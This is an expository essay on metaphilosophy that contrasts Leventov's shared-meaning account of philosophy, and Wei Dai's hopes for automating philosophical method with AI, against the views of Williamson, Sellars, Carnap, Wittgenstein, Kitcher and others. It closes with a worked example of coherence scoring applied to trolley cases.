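# What Philosophy Is For: Shared Meaning, Truth and the Prospect of Automating Philosophical Method

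## What metaphilosophy asks, and the claim about shared meaning

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what it aims at and what methods it uses. For example, philosophers argue about whether people have free will, and in metaphilosophy they study why that argument has lasted so many centuries and whether more of it could ever settle the question. Perhaps philosophers haven't found the right answer yet, or perhaps there is no right answer and the arguing serves some other purpose. The choice between these explanations changes what counts as doing philosophy well.

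Metaphilosophy is an old subject. *On What It Is*, a scholarly volume on the field, traces it from Plato's *Sophist* to Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy*. The volume adds that metaphilosophical questions become pressing when the world around philosophers changes quickly, for instance when new disciplines appear and philosophers have to work out how their own field relates to them. Any theory of what philosophy is will itself be philosophy, so its claims about philosophy in general also apply to the theory.

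### An answer from 2023

In July 2023, Wei Dai and Roman Leventov disagreed on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, about how well anyone understands philosophy. Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces Dai as a computer engineer with a background in cryptography and long-standing interests in AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy. Leventov describes himself as an independent researcher of ethics, AI safety and AI impacts. Dai had written that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. Leventov replied that he understood philosophy only somewhat less well than science.

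His reason was the shared-meaning account of what philosophy is for. He wrote that the word "philosophy" covers several overlapping things, and that no single precise definition of its function fits them all. But it seemed to him that philosophy's most important function is to give people coherent stories, which help them create shared meaning and motivation.

Leventov thought the pattern was fairly evident in religion (taken as a kind of philosophy), moral philosophy, metaphilosophy itself and most applied philosophy, which works on the questions of a particular field, from physics to art. He didn't argue for these examples, and some are more convincing than others, so the list is more useful for suggesting where to look for the pattern than as evidence of it. A religion gives its members a common account of why they are here and what they should do, and it would be hard to describe religion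 without mentioning this. A moral theory can do something similar. People who become convinced that everyone's welfare counts equally have a reason to give money to strangers, and others who share that conviction give too. It is much less clear who shares meaning through the philosophy of physics, or what it motivates anyone to do. Philosophers argue about what quantum mechanics describes, but most physicists can continue their calculations whichever side is winning.

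Leventov linked to an earlier source for the idea. In June 2023, *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)*, by the pseudonymous ukc10014, reported on an attempt to do philosophy with the help of language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Most of the essay is in ukc10014's voice, but *Cyborgism*, the series it belongs to, lists Leventov as a co-author, so the June essay and the July comment are not independent sources for the view.

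The essay offers several guesses about why people keep doing philosophy. Religions may once have reduced violence or disease and encouraged people to help one another, and people may stay religious today partly for social bonding and signalling. Another guess, which ukc10014 calls less charitable, is that philosophy might often be a word game in which the writer arranges a story until it appears coherent and persuasive. Many readers jump from finding such a story coherent to concluding that it must, in some sense, be true. ukc10014 thinks human brains and language models are both naturally disposed to do this. This is a conjecture, since the essay reports no test of it and ukc10014 disclaims any rigorous or quantified study.

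A footnote narrows the conjecture, leaving out much of what university departments teach. It splits philosophy into a "memetic" kind, where ideas spread for social reasons, and a "scientific" kind. The memetic kind includes normative ethics (theories of how people ought to act) and the philosophies of physics, biology, art, religion, medicine and politics. The scientific kind includes the theory of knowledge, metaphysics, questions about the nature of morality, and general stances such as pragmatism. Leventov's list in July comes mostly from the memetic side.

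The tone also changed between June and July. In the essay a coherent story is something that might fool the reader, and in the comment it is the most important thing philosophy has to offer. These are compatible. A story that people wrongly take to be true can still give them a common purpose, and it may do so only *because* they take it to be true. (Members of a congregation who regarded their creed as merely well constructed would probably not get much motivation out of it.)

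### Function, coherence and truth

The function of a practice is what it does for the people who keep it up, which is separate from whether its statements are true. For example, the content of "How are you?" is a question about someone's health, but the greeting's function is to acknowledge the other person and open a conversation, and it works even when neither of them cares about the answer. Enfield, in *How Stories Help Us Make Sense of the World*, gives another example from his time as a linguist in a village in central Laos. One evening he stood outside a house and called out, in the Kri language, "May I enter?" He was asking for permission, but his evening visits were a courtesy to his new neighbours and a chance to meet people and practise speaking.

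Philosophy can leave people with false beliefs about the world, whereas a greeting like "How are you?" does not. A treatise on the soul, for example, contains statements that its readers may believe.

Coherence is how well a set of statements fit together, by supporting and not contradicting one another. A statement is true, in the ordinary sense, if things are as it describes them. Coherent statements can easily be false. A suspect might claim to have been at home watching a film, recount the plot and mention that the neighbour's dog barked at ten. These details all support one another, but the suspect may still have been across town. If a second suspect has an equally coherent alibi that contradicts the first, at least one of the alibis is false. Some philosophers reject the ordinary view of truth and hold a coherence theory, on which a statement is true just when it fits with some specified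 body of other statements. On this theory, a false alibi is false because it doesn't fit with the rest of what people know about that evening. Whether a statement counts as true therefore depends on which body of statements one picks.

The remaining part of the account is motivation, which an argument from outside philosophy connects with stories. *Public Narrative Collective Action and Power*, a text on how people come to act together, distinguishes how to act from why one must. It says that analytic thinking helps with the how, but that people turn to narrative for the why, because a narrative can move them from knowing that something is good to caring about it. If this is right, it makes the shared-meaning account more plausible for a sermon or a manifesto. It gives the account less support for a journal article on the semantics of conditionals, which has plenty of analysis and hardly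 any narrative.

### Why people practise, and what status their statements have

When Dai pressed him, Leventov separated the question of why people practise philosophy from the question of what status philosophical statements have, and in particular whether they can be true.

He assigned the question of why people practise philosophy to anthropology and social psychology, and he allowed that it could have several answers at once. People may do philosophy to answer difficult questions, to show off, or to make their picture of the world more coherent, which he regards as a deep drive in conscious creatures that later spread into language. Because his list includes finding answers, even on his view some people do philosophy because they want to get something right.

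In his reply about status, he contrasted philosophy with science. The core of a scientific theory is a mathematical model, which scientists judge by how well it fits the evidence and neighbouring models. A work of philosophy is a text, which readers judge by whether it agrees with science, with itself, and with other philosophical texts that the philosopher has picked more or less arbitrarily. He added that scientists also pick which theories they want theirs to match. He made an exception for "foundational" philosophies such as pragmatism, whose success depends on the coherence of the whole set of theories they hold together. He would rather not use the word "truth" outside logic, but if forced to, he would choose some version of the coherence theory.

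The separation is useful well beyond this exchange, because answering one of the questions doesn't settle the other. A child may learn multiplication tables to please a parent, but that motive has no bearing on whether seven times eight is fifty-six. A horoscope can comfort someone even when its forecast is wrong. So evidence that philosophy gives people shared meaning, however strong, doesn't establish whether any philosophical statement is true, and proof that a statement is true would tell us little about why anyone investigated it.

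### Three claims inside the account

It is easy to slide from a modest version of the shared-meaning account to a sweeping one without noticing. Three claims need separating:

- *Existence*: philosophy does supply coherent stories that help people craft shared meaning and motivation.
- *Priority*: this is the most important thing philosophy does.
- *Exclusivity*: philosophy does nothing more than this, and its questions have no true answers.

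Existence is cheap to establish. A few well-documented groups that drew their common purpose from a body of philosophical ideas would be enough.

Ranking shared meaning above philosophy's other functions requires a scale of importance. Importance could mean how many people a function reaches, what philosophers themselves are trying to do, or what the world would lose if the function disappeared, and the ranking could easily differ between these scales. Shared meaning would rank very high by the number of people reached, because of religion. A quite different function to compare it with is helping people reason about new kinds of problem, which Dai, in ukc10014's summary, suggests philosophy may do.

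Exclusivity is the most vulnerable of the claims, because a single philosophical question with a correct answer would refute it. It also combines a statement about what philosophy does with one about truth, although Leventov had separated these two questions.

Leventov holds the existence and priority claims. He disavows the idea that philosophy has a single function, and did so both before and after Dai objected that the exclusive version would undermine itself. His position on truth is harder to place. He doesn't say that philosophical questions lack true answers, but the only truth he would grant them is a kind of coherence, and Dai wants more than that. Dai accepts the existence claim, but tentatively holds that philosophy is also a method of answering confusing questions, many of which seem to have true or false answers. The two are therefore closer than the exchange first suggests,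 and they differ mostly on priority, the kind of truth available, and whether anybody understands the method.

### Where automation comes in

That last disagreement matters in practice because people might be able to automate a method they understand well enough. Leventov thought in 2023 that AI was already very good at the story-giving role in many cases, though he expected it to struggle with a request for a completely novel interpretation of quantum mechanics. ukc10014 found the language models of the time useful for summaries and lists of questions, but they did little to develop an argument, and the human still did most of the reasoning. The two reports are compatible if producing a coherent story and working out a new argument are different skills, which is roughly what we would expect if Dai is right.

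Dai thinks that some humans have a method for answering philosophical questions and that nobody can yet explain it. ukc10014 summarises three options Dai sees: people could solve the important philosophical problems themselves, understand the process of philosophy well enough to program it (as they can for mathematics), or leave both jobs to an AI that somehow learns from humans. Programming the process requires solving metaphilosophy first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai says the breakthrough he has in mind would be a solution to how people should deliberate about topics such as values, convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he guesses from comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), three years after the exchange with Leventov,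 he still lists humanity's failure to understand the nature of philosophy among its main flaws.

Another item on the same list of flaws shows how far the two standards of success can differ. Dai thinks that people are easy to manipulate with plausible-sounding philosophical arguments, and he cites two cases of people going wrong in this way: Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational self-interest, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. Both gave many followers a story that seemed coherent to them, a sense of shared meaning and strong motivation. If philosophy only had to supply these things, both would count as successes, and an AI that could produce more of the same would be a capable philosopher.

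It is also much easier to check whether an AI's story has moved its readers than whether its answer to a philosophical question is correct. A researcher can ask the readers whether the story moved them, but philosophical questions usually aren't verifiable, meaning that people can't check the answers by proof, by experiment or by waiting to see what happens. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this the biggest part of the challenge in getting AI to do philosophy well, but still thinks success is reasonably likely. If ukc10014 is right that readers tend to take a coherent story for a true one, then the fact that readers find an answer convincing is weak evidence that it is correct, and training an AI to convince them could make the problem worse.

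## Rival accounts of what philosophy is

Many philosophers would deny that shared meaning is the main point of philosophy, but they disagree about what the main point is. Some think that philosophers seek knowledge much as mathematicians do. Others think philosophers should fit everything people know into one picture, repair the concepts people think with, or serve the needs of their culture. These accounts overlap, and there are others, such as the ancient idea of philosophy as a way of life.

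A small example helps to compare these accounts. A man looks at a clock that reads three o'clock and sets his watch to three. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago and he happened to look when it was right. Does he know that it's three?

### A science, but not a natural science

Timothy Williamson, a logician at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science in the way mathematics is. He developed the view in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) and defended it more briefly in *Armchair Philosophy* (2019). On this view, philosophers want knowledge of the world. A metaphysician who studies time, for instance, mostly wants to know about time itself, not just our concept of it. Like mathematicians, philosophers can do much of their work in an armchair, though Williamson thinks they would be foolish to ignore experiments that bear on their questions.

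The stopped clock is a good example of armchair work. Philosophers often used to define knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows that something is the case exactly when:

- it is the case,
- the person believes it, and
- the person has good reason to believe it.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples, and the stopped clock is a case of the same kind. It is three o'clock, the man believes that it is, and he has a good reason, since clocks are usually right and nothing about this one looked odd. He meets all the conditions. But he doesn't seem to know the time, because the clock would have read three whenever he had looked. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

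1. A situation like this could happen.
2. If it happened, the man would have a justified true belief that it was three o'clock, but he wouldn't know it.
3. So someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge, and the definition is wrong.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Some philosophers call such a judgement an intuition and worry about relying on it. Williamson treats it as an ordinary judgement about what would be true in an imagined situation, like the judgement that you would see a tree if you looked around in the middle of a forest. People often need to be reliable at judgements of this kind, because they choose between options by working out what would happen if they took each one. Williamson has also created real cases of this type by tricking lecture audiences. He reports that critics are just as uneasy about the verdict on a real case as on an imagined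 one, which suggests that imagination isn't the source of their doubt.

Refuting a definition is easier than finding a good theory. Williamson recommends abduction, or inference to the best explanation, for theories. He takes the idea from Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1907 that mathematicians tend to believe their first principles because they can see that the consequences are true. A philosopher can likewise defend a few simple principles by showing how much they explain.

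In messier areas, such as ethics, informative principles without exceptions are rare, so Williamson recommends building models, which are deliberately simplified descriptions. For example, a biologist who wonders why species tend to have two sexes and not three can work out what would happen to an imaginary species with three. Philosophers have built similar models of knowledge and ignorance, which let them reason carefully about sentences like "John knows that Mary knows that John knows". For Williamson, philosophy succeeds when it produces knowledge, and much of its progress consists of replacing models with better ones.

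The Gettier case fits the part about refutation better than the part about models. *On Williamson, Kitcher, The Great Endarkenment (pt. II) and Meta-Expertise*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, quotes Williamson as having learned from working with an economist that a mismatch between a model and reality is unsurprising, and that only a better model displaces a model. The stopped clock refutes "justified true belief" if that is a definition of knowledge, but if it is a model, the clock only shows that the model leaves something out, and philosophers still need to find a better one. They have proposed many since 1963 and haven't agreed on any. Williamson himself proposes that philosophers stop trying to define knowledge and use it to explain other things, such as evidence.

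Daniel Dennett agrees with most of this but raises what is probably the most serious objection. Philosophers who build a tidy theory to fit the verdicts they share with their colleagues may learn only what people like themselves think. Dennett calls this auto-anthropology. He compares these philosophers with Patrick Hayes, who tried to formalise the everyday physics of liquids. Siphons are impossible in everyday physics, but Hayes knew that he was describing what people believe about liquids, not how liquids behave. Philosophers who do the same for space or causation may not realise that they are only describing beliefs.

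Evidence has weakened one version of this worry. Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher, cites 30 studies with 12,696 participants in total, and concludes that people's verdicts on philosophical cases are surprisingly similar across cultures, ages and genders. Some verdicts do vary. For example, Western and Asian participants differ in their judgements about reference, the relation between a name and what it names. But the Gettier verdict is among the stable ones, so the verdict on the clock is probably not a quirk of Western academics. Williamson himself points out, however, that a universal verdict could still be wrong, because all humans might share a bias, just as nearly everyone falls for the same optical illusions.

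Williamson replies to Dennett that nobody has said clearly what an intuition is. Psychologists call a judgement intuitive if it doesn't rest on conscious reasoning, which includes seeing that a cup is on the table and knowing that two and two make four. All reasoning starts from such judgements, so nobody can avoid them. He adds that philosophers' evidence is everything that people know, including physics. His reply is convincing for the clock case, since people use the verb "know" every day and often find out when they have misapplied it. It is less convincing for whether a statue and its clay are two objects or one, because hardly anything in daily life would correct a mistake about that. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson has become more suspicious of intuitive verdicts. He argues that some come from mental shortcuts that occasionally give wrong answers, and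 that philosophers who complicate a theory to fit every verdict may be fitting it to errors.

### Understanding how things hang together

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought philosophers have no subject matter of their own. If they had one, he reasoned, they could hand it over to specialists, as they have already done with mathematics and psychology. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars (1962) says philosophy aims to understand "how things in the broadest possible sense of the term hang together". These things include cabbages, numbers, duties and death. Historians need some sense of how historical thinking relates to the rest of what people know, and a historian who reflects on that is already thinking philosophically.

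For Sellars, a philosopher succeeds when they can find their way around this whole landscape while questioning any part of it. He compares this skill to knowing how to find a proof, as opposed to knowing that each step of a given proof follows. But he adds that the skill requires knowing many truths. His account is therefore truth-directed, even though a successful philosopher doesn't end up with a list of answers.

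The main obstacle is that modern people have two pictures of themselves, each meant to be complete. In the *manifest image*, a human being is a person who thinks, sees colours, makes choices and has duties. This image includes careful observation and statistics, and leaves out only the kind of scientific reasoning that explains what people can perceive by positing things they can't. The *scientific image* comes from that reasoning, and in it a human being is a complex physical system. Sellars wants philosophers to fuse the two images, as the brain fuses the views from two eyes into one scene with depth.

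His best-known example is a pink ice cube. Pieces of wood can form a ladder when none of them is a ladder, because being a ladder is just a matter of the pieces having certain shapes and a certain arrangement. Pink seems different. The cube looks pink in every region, however small, but the particles of physics have no colour, and no arrangement of them seems to add up to pink. Saying that the pink is only in the observer's mind doesn't help much, because the observer's brain consists of particles too.

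Sellars found thoughts easier than colours to fit into a scientific account of the brain. People conceive of a thought by the role it plays, as they conceive of castling in chess, which is the same move whatever the pieces look like. A thought could therefore turn out to be a process in the brain. But people conceive of a sensation of pink by its quality, which seems to be missing from the neurons. Sellars's account of philosophy describes this problem well, since neither a physicist who studied only particles nor a painter who studied only colours would ever meet it.

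The two images may not fit together, however. *The Prospects for Reconciling Sellars' Images* argues that people can tolerate occasional errors in common sense, but would find a systematic clash with science much harder to accept. On colour, Sellars could only hope for a reconciliation. He said that science was incomplete, and that a later physics might treat particles as a convenient simplification of something more basic, which could have sensory qualities as a genuine feature.

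His answer about persons is better. He argues that calling someone a person partly means counting them as a fellow member of a community, with rights and duties, and sharing intentions of the form "we shall do such-and-such". An intention doesn't describe anything, so it can't contradict physics. Philosophers then have to *join* the language of intentions to the scientific image, which is easier than reconciling two rival descriptions. Likewise, when we say that the man with the stopped clock doesn't know the time, we judge him by a standard that a complete description of his neurons and the clock's gears wouldn't contain.

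Another doubt is whether there is a single scientific image, given how much the sciences differ. Dorato (2023), in *On Sellars' Attempt to Build a Synoptic Image of the World*, accepts that the sciences use many methods but argues that they share the common purpose of justifying beliefs by evidence, explanatory power and experimental accuracy. This unifies the standards of the sciences, but Sellars also wanted a unified picture of the world, which is a much larger goal.

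The end of Sellars's essay comes close to the shared-meaning account. He hopes that people who describe their circumstances in scientific terms, and their purposes in the language of a community, will stop feeling that the world of science is alien to them. But he doesn't think usefulness determines what is true. He grants that the everyday framework of coloured objects serves people well, but denies that it is the final account of what exists. He thinks science could explain why the framework works even though it is, strictly speaking, mistaken.

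### Clarifying and repairing concepts

Sellars's phrase about finding one's way around recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that a philosophical problem has the form of not knowing one's way about. For Wittgenstein, though, people get lost in their own language. He belongs with philosophers who think their job is to work on concepts and leave the facts to others. They think philosophy succeeds when it frees people from a confusion or gives them a better tool for thinking. They disagree about whether to replace a troublesome concept, leave it alone or redesign it for social ends.

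Rudolf Carnap wanted philosophers to replace vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, a method he called explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should resemble the old one, be exact, be fruitful (meaning that people can state many general truths with it) and be as simple as the other requirements allow. Zoologists did something like this when they adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales. Carnap's main philosophical example was probability. He argued that people use the word both for how strongly the evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run, so some disputes about what probability really is were between people talking about different things. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false, because the old concept isn't exact enough to check the new one against.

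Wittgenstein thought ordinary concepts were fine as they were. One of his examples is Augustine's puzzle about measuring time. The past no longer exists, the future doesn't exist yet, and the present has no length, so what is there to measure? Wittgenstein suggested that the puzzle comes from an unnoticed comparison with measuring a strip that moves past a small window. If measuring an hour were like that, it would be impossible. Once people look at what they do when they time something, they can see that it isn't like that, and the puzzle goes away. They haven't learned anything new about time, and they continue to use the word as before.

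Conceptual engineering is the current name for assessing concepts and improving the defective ones. It takes up Carnap's willingness to change concepts, but for moral and political purposes as well as scientific ones. In a 2000 paper, for example, Sally Haslanger proposed definitions of gender and race chosen for their use in fighting injustice. She didn't claim that they matched what most people already meant.

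These approaches treat the stopped clock differently. A follower of Carnap might replace "know" with a measure of how well the man's evidence supports his belief. The evidence supports it very well, and on this view there is no further question about whether he *really* knows. A follower of Wittgenstein would look at when people ordinarily say that someone knows the time, and might find that this practice doesn't need a definition. A conceptual engineer would ask what a concept of knowledge is for, perhaps to identify people whose word others can rely on, and whether the present concept does that well.

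Peter Strawson made the best-known objection to Carnap in 1963. He said that offering a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an ordinary one changes the subject, like handing a physiology textbook to a person who wishes they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that cutting very thin slices of tissue requires a microtome. This is a good answer about probability, because scientists and insurers need a more precise concept than the ordinary one. It won't satisfy someone who wonders whether her choices are free and learns only that philosophers have found a more convenient use for the word "free".

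The objection doesn't apply to Wittgenstein, who keeps the old concepts. His difficulty is that some problems remain after careful attention to language, and the pink ice cube seems to be one of them. Williamson is more dismissive of the whole group because he thinks the supposed contrast between conceptual questions for philosophers and factual questions for scientists depends on an unworkable theory of concepts. Vadim Vasilyev, who wrote the afterword to the same discussion, hopes to save conceptual analysis by using it to study people's natural beliefs, such as the belief that other people have minds, and how these beliefs depend on one another.

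### Answering the needs of a culture

The last group of philosophers starts from what philosophy does for people, and so has most in common with the shared-meaning account. John Dewey's history of philosophy in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) closely resembles Leventov's account. Dewey traced philosophy back to the stories and customs that held early communities together. As craftsmen and other practical people learned more about how things work, their knowledge began to conflict with tradition. Greek philosophers then tried to justify the traditional values by reason, and presented the result as knowledge of ultimate reality. Dewey wanted philosophers to drop this pretense and help people deal openly with the social and moral conflicts of their own time.

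In *Philosophy as Cultural Politics* (2007), Richard Rorty treated philosophy as part of a culture's argument about which words to use and which topics to discuss. He thought philosophers should drop the question of whether a way of talking matches reality, and he preferred to ask what would happen if people talked that way.

Philip Kitcher's *What's the Use of Philosophy?* (2023) is a recent and more cautious statement. In his response to critics, *Reply to Commentators* (2024), Kitcher writes that for two thousand years philosophers gave readers tools for making sense of their lives and their world. He mentions Goethe reading Kant and Thomas Mann reading Schopenhauer. Most analytic philosophers, he says, no longer provide such tools. He thinks philosophy succeeds when it makes human lives go better, for instance by helping people see what is valuable or by clearing up a confusion.

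On Kitcher's account, some recent work on knowledge is also worthwhile. Amia Srinivasan has argued that a person who senses someone else's prejudice can *know* about it without being able to explain how. Kitcher thinks it would be good if this were widely accepted, especially in legal settings. He sees no such value in the long literature on cases like the stopped clock. Strevens writes in *Philosophy as a Science and as a Humanity* that Kitcher sees analytic philosophers as highly intelligent people working on abstruse puzzles whose value they mostly can't explain. Strevens defends the literature on knowledge as the study of a standard of security that matters deeply to people. Kitcher asks which readers have benefited from it, and what they learned. If the lesson is that certainty is out of reach, he says, Dewey and others had already taught it. These are fair questions, but they also apply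 to Kitcher's own account, because Goethe and Mann were not typical readers.

Kitcher thinks Williamson's best objection is that nobody can tell in advance which philosophy will be useful. Jaakko Hintikka developed the logic of knowledge in the early 1960s with no application in view, and economists and computer scientists later found important uses for it. A funder who demanded visible benefits would have turned him down. Kitcher accepts that the example is a challenge but replies that one success doesn't justify a policy. A long record of unexpected uses has earned mathematicians the freedom to follow their curiosity, and he doubts that pure philosophy has a comparable record. He thinks that without one, philosophers who hope to influence another field would do better to work with the people in it. The disagreement depends partly on how common cases like Hintikka's are, and neither side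 has counted them.

Schliesser (2024), in *Synthetic Philosophy*, also wants a synthesis but urges readers to resist Kitcher's approach. He starts from intellectual specialisation, which creates political and epistemic problems and gives philosophers an opportunity.

Kitcher and Leventov both begin with what philosophy does for people, and both think it helps them see how things fit together. They differ mainly over what counts as success. For Kitcher, a philosophy has to improve people's lives and understanding, so Dai's examples of Objectivism and dialectical materialism wouldn't succeed merely because they inspired many people. Kitcher also still seeks correct answers. He says that people who disagree about morality want a way to find out who is right, and he has tried to provide one. Rorty is closer to Leventov on truth, but he often wanted to disrupt the way a community talks, which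 can make its members lose the meaning they already share.

The shared-meaning account is also more social than Kitcher's. He writes mainly about individual readers, and concedes to Rahel Jaeggi, a sympathetic critic, that he sometimes overlooks benefits that reach people through better institutions. But philosophy can change a reader or reform an institution without a group having a common story.

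### What each account predicts

All of these philosophers could accept that philosophy sometimes supplies shared meaning, but their accounts conflict with the claim that this is its most important role. None of the accounts includes a list of predictions, so the predictions in this table are inferences from each philosopher's view of what philosophy is.

| Account | Agreement | Effects on people | Usefulness |
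|---|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | Strong within groups that share a story, weak between them | A common purpose and more motivation, whether or not the story is true | High for religions and movements, low for most technical work |
| Science that seeks knowledge | Specialists slowly converge on better models and abandon refuted theories | Mainly more accurate beliefs | Sometimes large, but hard to foresee |
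| How things hang together | Wider on what the conflicts are than on how to resolve them, and unsettled again when science changes | A better grasp of how one field bears on another | Greatest where fields meet |
| Work on concepts | Agreement on which concept suits a purpose, or loss of interest in the old question | Fewer disputes in which people talk past each other | Greatest where people adopt the new concepts |
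| Needs of a culture | Varies with the problems that each culture faces | Readers outside universities understand their lives better | Visible in people's lives or in institutions |

Convergence is better evidence for Williamson's view if it happens among people who began with different commitments and changed their minds because of arguments. Members of a religious order may agree as firmly as mathematicians do, but they may have joined because they already agreed.

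Evidence that readers of philosophy feel more purpose would likewise fit Leventov's account and Kitcher's equally well. A researcher could separate the two by testing whether a persuasive but mistaken philosophy does its readers as much good as a sound one. Cases of practical usefulness like Hintikka's favour Williamson's account, because a theory whose only merit was to unite its readers probably wouldn't help anyone design a computer system.

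## Arguments about whether shared meaning could be the core

Dai thinks one version of the shared-meaning account undermines itself, because accepting it would take away the reason for accepting it. An account of philosophy with this flaw can fail before anyone gathers evidence about it.

### Does the account undermine itself?

Dai's target is the exclusive version, on which philosophy only supplies shared meaning and its questions have no true answers. In steps, his argument is:

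1. Suppose that no philosophical claim is true or false.
2. This supposition is itself a philosophical claim.
3. So the supposition isn't true or false either.
4. So nobody can accept it on the ground that it is true.

People accept some things for other reasons, however. If philosophical claims succeed by giving people meaning and motivation, perhaps the exclusive version can succeed in the same way. Dai replies that he would find it rather demotivating to think that most of the philosophical questions he cares about have no true answers, so for him the claim fails by that standard too. This reply is more personal than the numbered argument, since someone who has spent years worrying about free will might be relieved to hear that the question has no true answer.

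Critics of logical positivism, a movement that began in Vienna in the 1920s, made a similar objection. Under the positivists' verification principle, a statement is meaningful only if its truth or falsity follows from the meanings of its words, as with "All bachelors are unmarried", or if people could in principle check it by observation, as with "There is a teapot in the kitchen". The principle itself seems to meet neither condition, so it looks meaningless by its own standard. A. J. Ayer answered in 1946 that he meant it as a definition, and Carnap preferred to treat such principles as proposals about which language to use. A proposal can't be false, which removes the difficulty, but people are free to decline it. A defender of exclusivity could likewise *propose* that everyone stop calling philosophical claims true or false, and Rorty's advice to stop asking whether a way of talking matches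 reality is roughly such a proposal. Dai could decline it for the reason he has already given.

Another way out is to deny step 2. *Is Philosophy All About the Meaning of Life?*, an essay on what unites the subject, questions the common assumption that metaphilosophy is always a kind of philosophy. Palaeontologists aren't doing philosophy when they discuss whether their field can include the most recent geological epoch, and a discussion of what philosophers study may not be philosophy either. The claim that philosophy only supplies shared meaning could then be true or false without being philosophical, because it is about what a human practice does, and Leventov leaves such questions to anthropology and social psychology. But exclusivity also includes a claim about whether philosophical claims can be true, and the essay itself counts the epistemic status of philosophical theories as a philosophical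 topic. Denying step 2 therefore doesn't protect this second part of exclusivity, which is the part Dai's argument is about.

The argument doesn't affect the more modest claims that philosophy supplies shared meaning and that this is its most important role. Philosophy could matter mostly for the meaning that people share through it and still contain true and false claims, including the claim that this is why it matters. Neither Leventov nor Dai says that philosophy is *just* storytelling, but anyone who does still has to explain what kind of claim that is.

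### Coherence as the standard

Leventov's own view is harder to attack because it doesn't rule itself out. He judges philosophical texts by their coherence with science and with one another, and would treat truth as a kind of coherence, so his view can be true by fitting the right body of texts. He added that the coherence of a text is a matter for linguistics and cognitive science. If something besides coherence and the writer's likability or authority makes texts convincing, he would leave the question of their quality to neuropsychology.

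Dai answered with a comparison to mathematics. Before anyone had invented logic, he said, someone might have claimed that a proof is only as good as human brains find it convincing. Mathematicians now have a standard that even a convincing proof can fail. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

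Dai says only that he can't rule out philosophers finding a comparable standard. The comparison supports that claim, but not much more. Long before anyone wrote down rules of inference, people could check claims about numbers and triangles by counting and measuring. This gave them a reason to think that proofs could get something right, and philosophers have fewer checks of this kind.

Dai also said that in philosophy he often seems to be aiming at something more objective than fit with selected texts. His example was the claim that only coherence and neuropsychology determine the quality of a philosophical text. This seems to him either true or false, whichever books he compares it with. On a coherence theory, two philosophers who compared it with different books could reach opposite verdicts and both be right. The theory can allow this without contradiction, but it is hard to accept. How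 often it would happen depends on how many questions coherence leaves unsettled, which is difficult to judge without a more exact definition of coherence.

### A trolley problem in numbers

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, supply such a definition. They start with a set of elements, such as beliefs, and with links between pairs of them:

- A *positive link* joins two elements that fit together, for instance because one explains the other. A person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both.
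- A *negative link* joins two elements that conflict. A person satisfies it by accepting exactly one of them.

Each link has a weight representing its strength. The coherence score of a set of choices is the total weight of the links it satisfies, and the most coherent view is the one with the highest score. Thagard and Verbeurgt apply this to many kinds of reasoning, including reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust moral principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together.

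A pair of cases from ethics shows how the scoring works. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Consider four elements:

- **U**: maximise welfare.
- **R**: never cause a death.
- **S**: divert the trolley.
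- **B**: do not push the man.

U supports S and R supports B, so each pair has a positive link with a weight of 3. U conflicts with B because pushing the man would save more people than it would kill, so they have a negative link with a weight of 2. R conflicts with S because diverting the trolley causes a death, and their negative link has a weight of 1. The weights are only illustrative.

| Accepted | Score from links | With 2 for S and 1 for B | With 1 for S and 2 for B |
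|---|---|---|---|
| U and S | 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 | 11 | 10 |
| R and B | 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 | 10 | 11 |
| All four | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 | 9 |
| S and B | 2 + 1 = 3 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who accepts only U and S satisfies every link and scores 9. Someone who accepts only R and B also scores 9, even though the two disagree about all four elements. The links give no reason to prefer either.

The tie doesn't depend on the weights, because whether a person satisfies a link depends only on whether they treat its two elements alike or differently. If they reverse every acceptance and rejection, they still treat each pair as they did before, so the score stays the same. In a *pure* coherence problem, where no element has any standing of its own, every solution therefore has a mirror solution. In *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) find this implausible as a theory of belief. A person could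 decide that Amsterdam isn't the capital of the Netherlands and that the Moon is made of cheese, reverse all their other beliefs too, and be exactly as coherent as before.

We can't use coherence alone to choose between incompatible systems, just as we couldn't with the two suspects' alibis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this the alternative systems objection. Most coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Thagard and Verbeurgt do this with *discriminating* coherence problems, which favor some elements but still allow people to reject them if they fit badly with the rest.

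Suppose that accepting S earns a bonus of 2 and accepting B earns 1. Accepting U and S then scores 11, and accepting R and B scores 10. If we swap the bonuses, the scores are reversed. Someone very sure of both verdicts might give each a bonus of 4. Accepting all four elements would then score 14, against 13 for either U and S or R and B, even though two pairs among the four conflict. Thagard and Verbeurgt point out that a coherence theory of *truth* may need a stricter rule here, since contradictory statements can't both be true.

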